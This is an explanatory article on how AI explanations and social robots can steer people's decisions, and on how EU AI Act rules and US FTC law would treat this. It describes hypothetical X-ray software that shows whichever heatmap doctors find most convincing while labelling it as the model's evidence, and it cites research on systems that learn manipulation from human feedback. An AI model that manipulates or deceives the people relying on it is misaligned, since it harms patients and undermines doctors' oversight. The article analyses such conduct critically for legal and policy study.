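In one experiment, a robot urged people to continue a tedious task. Nearly half kept obeying when it pressed them to go on, even though they knew they could stop at any time. So knowing you may leave doesn't always make leaving easy. But the experiment doesn't show that telling people about the robot's influence is useless, because knowing you can quit is different from knowing how a robot will try to stop you. Some participants said they continued because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, which is a practical reason rather than a social instinct.

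It is also unclear how much a robot's body adds to the problem. Andriella and colleagues cite healthcare studies in which people trusted robots more than tablets and followed the robots' instructions more. But other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version or a smart speaker.

Andriella and colleagues point out that people usually consent to a personalised robot collecting data, such as video or sound, but not to what the robot infers from it. Someone might let a robot record their voice without realising that it will use the recording to judge how easily they give in. Researchers often keep such aims from participants to avoid changing their behaviour, so experiments on personalised influence rarely test informed consent to it.

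Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots show when they are recording or using stored data, reveal what they have inferred, and let people adjust the amount of personalisation for each task. They would restrict emotional appeals and persuasive guidance unless users or others with a stake in the decision explicitly allow them. They also want users, experts and ethicists to help settle in advance the conflicts that would remain, such as whether a robot should stop a person with diabetes from eating several ice lollies.

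Berzuk and colleagues recommend keeping social robots but reducing the mismatch between appearance and reality, especially where it matters to the decision to consent. A robot that explains X-rays, for example, could raise its voice only for reasons that the model weighted heavily.

A doctor could reasonably agree to a specific rule, such as having the software show the evidence against a finding after the doctor has accepted ten in a row. The hospital could test whether the doctor understands the rule by asking them to predict what the software would show in a few sample cases. But the doctor's consent doesn't cover the patient, who bears the consequences of a wrong diagnosis and may not know any software was involved.

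## What does the law say about steering people with explanations?

In the European Union, the AI Act bans steering people with an AI's explanation only when it seriously impairs their ability to decide and is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also requires high-risk AI to be understandable, but the main requirements don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, and a company could arguably meet them with an explanation that makes people agree with the AI more without improving their judgment. The United States has no general federal law on AI explanations, but its ban on deceptive business practices doesn't require significant harm. No court in either place appears to have decided whether a heatmap, a robot's gesture or an AI's written reason was unlawfully manipulative.

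### What the AI Act bans

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and European Parliament amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

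The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
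4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to the person who decides, someone else or a group.

All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The guidelines recommend a narrow reading because the fines are the highest in the Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

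Two imaginary systems show how the conditions might apply. In one hospital, X-ray software shows whichever heatmap doctors find most convincing and labels it as the model's evidence. In another, a robot points at the region the model used. Both meet the first condition, because a company sells the system and a hospital uses it. The judgments on the other conditions are inferences from the text and the guidelines.

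### Is the technique subliminal, manipulative or deceptive?

Subliminal techniques typically use images or sounds too brief or faint for people to notice, whereas a heatmap and a pointing arm are easy to see. But the European Commission also counts "misdirection" as subliminal, which means drawing attention to one thing to stop people noticing another. That could cover a robot that points at a patch to keep the doctor from seeing evidence against the finding. A court might not accept this reading, since the Act refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" and the doctor can see the robot point. The honest robot carries even less legal risk because its pointing isn't meant to hide anything.

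The convincing heatmap fits better in the other two categories, deceptive and manipulative techniques. The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people in a way that undermines their free choice, and the heatmap's label is false. Manipulative techniques are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines their autonomy. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they adjusted explanations to match each participant's criteria.

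The Commission also says manipulation doesn't have to be hidden or intentional, though philosophers disagree on both points. People may know about an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it. A system might also learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give it better feedback when it uses them, and the guidelines cite work by Carroll and colleagues on this point. Software that tests different screens and keeps the one doctors accept most could therefore fall under the ban even if its designers never looked at the screens.

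The ban doesn't apply to incidental manipulative behaviour as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. The guidelines treat factual mistakes by generative AI similarly, provided that the company has warned users and built in safeguards. This leniency may not extend to systems meant for sensitive settings such as healthcare, so a provider whose language model invents reasons for a diagnosis would have a weaker defence than one whose model invents reasons to watch a film.

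### Does it distort the doctor's decision?

Either an objective or an effect is enough. The convincing heatmap has the objective, because the software selects maps for how well they persuade. The European Commission distinguishes the objective a system pursues from its advertised purpose, so this holds even if the manual says the system's purpose is to detect collapsed lungs. With the honest robot, an investigator would have to show an effect.

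The effect also has to be substantial. The guidelines base this test on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that directive, authorities only have to prove that a practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision, not that it actually changed anyone's. For the AI Act, they would usually consider an average member of the group the system targets, here doctors. If the system personalises its influence, they could consider a particular doctor instead.

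Experiments could supply some of the evidence, but a rise in acceptance wouldn't be enough. Kayser and colleagues found that written reasons misled people more than heatmaps did, which suggests that some decisions changed, but not that anyone's ability to decide was substantially reduced. The case would be stronger if experiments showed that doctors misunderstood what they were looking at and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. There is hardly any evidence either way about pointing.

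The guidelines set a high standard for an "informed decision", which includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few doctors know how much a heatmap influences them, so by that standard many ordinary explanations leave people uninformed. Most of those explanations still fall outside the ban, because it also requires a manipulative technique and significant harm.

According to the guidelines, the Court of Justice has treated even accurate information as potentially misleading under consumer law if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A robot could raise the same problem even if every reason it stressed for a finding were true.

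### Is significant harm likely?

The Act covers harm to "another person", so a patient's injury counts even though the software influenced the doctor. The European Commission suggests looking at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In *Regulating the Unseen*, Denemark (2025) still finds the notion of significant harm ambiguous.

The law is harder to apply when an explanation helps some patients and harms others. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 800 are right. As in the worked example at the start, the heatmap raises acceptance of right advice from 75% to 90% and of wrong advice from 50% to 80%. Doctors then accept 120 more right recommendations and 60 more wrong ones. They make 60 more correct decisions overall, but 60 patients get a wrong decision they would otherwise have avoided. If some of these patients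 are seriously injured, the wording of the Act seems to cover their injuries, but it doesn't specify whether the benefit to others cancels the harm.

The guidelines allow some weighing of benefits against harms, at least when both fall on the same person. For example, the Commission says a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not likely to cause significant harm, because the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. This leaves considerable room for well-meant steering. DynEmph, the robot that stressed reasons for buying or selling shares, would probably also be lawful under Article 5(1)(a), since the experiment gave no sign that it caused significant financial loss.

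The Commission regards influence as lawful persuasion when the system is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. It would even allow subliminal techniques in a language-learning app if users freely agreed to them. A hospital whose doctors understood and accepted how the software chose its explanations would have a better defence than one that hid the method. However, the guidelines don't discuss whether a doctor's consent is enough when the patient bears the risk.

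Using the convincing heatmap could therefore be illegal if someone proved that it substantially affected doctors and was likely to injure patients, but using the honest robot almost certainly wouldn't be. A robot that advises frail or disabled people is also subject to a separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The guidelines give the example of an assistive robot that forces older people into activities against their will and seriously damages their mental health. This ban doesn't require proof that anyone's ability to decide was impaired, but it still requires significant harm.

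Steering that does less damage may break other EU laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm, but it protects only consumers. The Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms, which wouldn't normally include software on a hospital's own computers.

### The duties to explain

Three other articles of the AI Act deal with understanding an AI's output. They apply to high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan and some that are part of regulated products.

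Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Providers must also supply instructions for use. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation methods as one way to help meet these requirements, but Article 13 doesn't require a heatmap, a written reason or any other particular cue.

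**Article 14** requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system, as appropriate, to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much.

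**Article 86** gives a person affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but not systems that are high-risk only because they form part of a regulated product. So a patient would usually have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of ordinary X-ray software.

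In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 13 and 14 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
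| Articles 13 and 14 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Apparently 2 August 2026, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet because of how the EU wrote the delay. The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and seems to have taken effect on the Act's general start date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. No court appears to have settled this.

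Some transparency rules started in August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). They cover AI that interacts directly with people, among other things. But telling a doctor that a robot runs on AI doesn't explain how the robot chooses where to point.

The July changes also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development.

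### How a company could comply without helping anyone judge

Suppose the X-ray company replaces its convincing heatmap with a faithful one, describes it accurately in the manual and adds a warning about automation bias. It could make a good argument that it meets Articles 13 and 14. But the research on catching AI mistakes shows that an explanation can be accurate and easy to read without making the answer easier to check, so the new map could still lead doctors to accept more of the AI's mistakes. Neither article explicitly requires the company to measure whether it does.

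The best counterargument is that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could decide that oversight isn't effective if doctors accept most of the AI's mistakes, and ask for tests that include wrong advice. Technical standards could make such tests routine. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

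In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They have a point, because a doctor can know about the bias and still not know which finding to doubt. They also want the standards to draw on research into how people work with AI.

Article 86 has a similar weakness. Suppose a bank tests two letters to people it has refused a loan. Both correctly give the main elements of the decision, but one sounds so reasonable that it halves the number of appeals, deterring even some people with good grounds. The bank could claim that either letter is clear and meaningful. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes a stricter view in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions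 effectively. On that reading, the more persuasive letter might fail. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, the Article 86 right will probably have limited practical impact anyway, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

### Deception and dark patterns in the United States

The main US law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. When a company aims a claim at doctors, the agency judges the claim by what doctors would know.

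The convincing heatmap is more likely to be illegal under this test than under the AI Act. Its label is a false claim about the product, which would probably matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy or rely on it. The FTC wouldn't need to show that a patient was likely to suffer significant harm. The honest robot involves no false claim, so it would probably be legal unless the company exaggerated its accuracy.

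The test for unfairness is closer to the EU's ban. It requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it explicitly weighs benefits against harm, so the 120 extra correct recommendations that doctors accepted would count in the company's favour.

The FTC has used these powers, along with a law on online subscriptions, against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle allegations that it had enrolled people in its Prime service without their consent and made it hard to cancel. That case was about sign-up and cancellation screens, not the reasons given for advice.

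A smaller case from 2025 is closer to AI explanations. The FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when it was only 53% accurate in tests on general text. The resulting order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A company's claim that its heatmap shows why an AI reached a diagnosis could also be tested, but the FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over such a claim.
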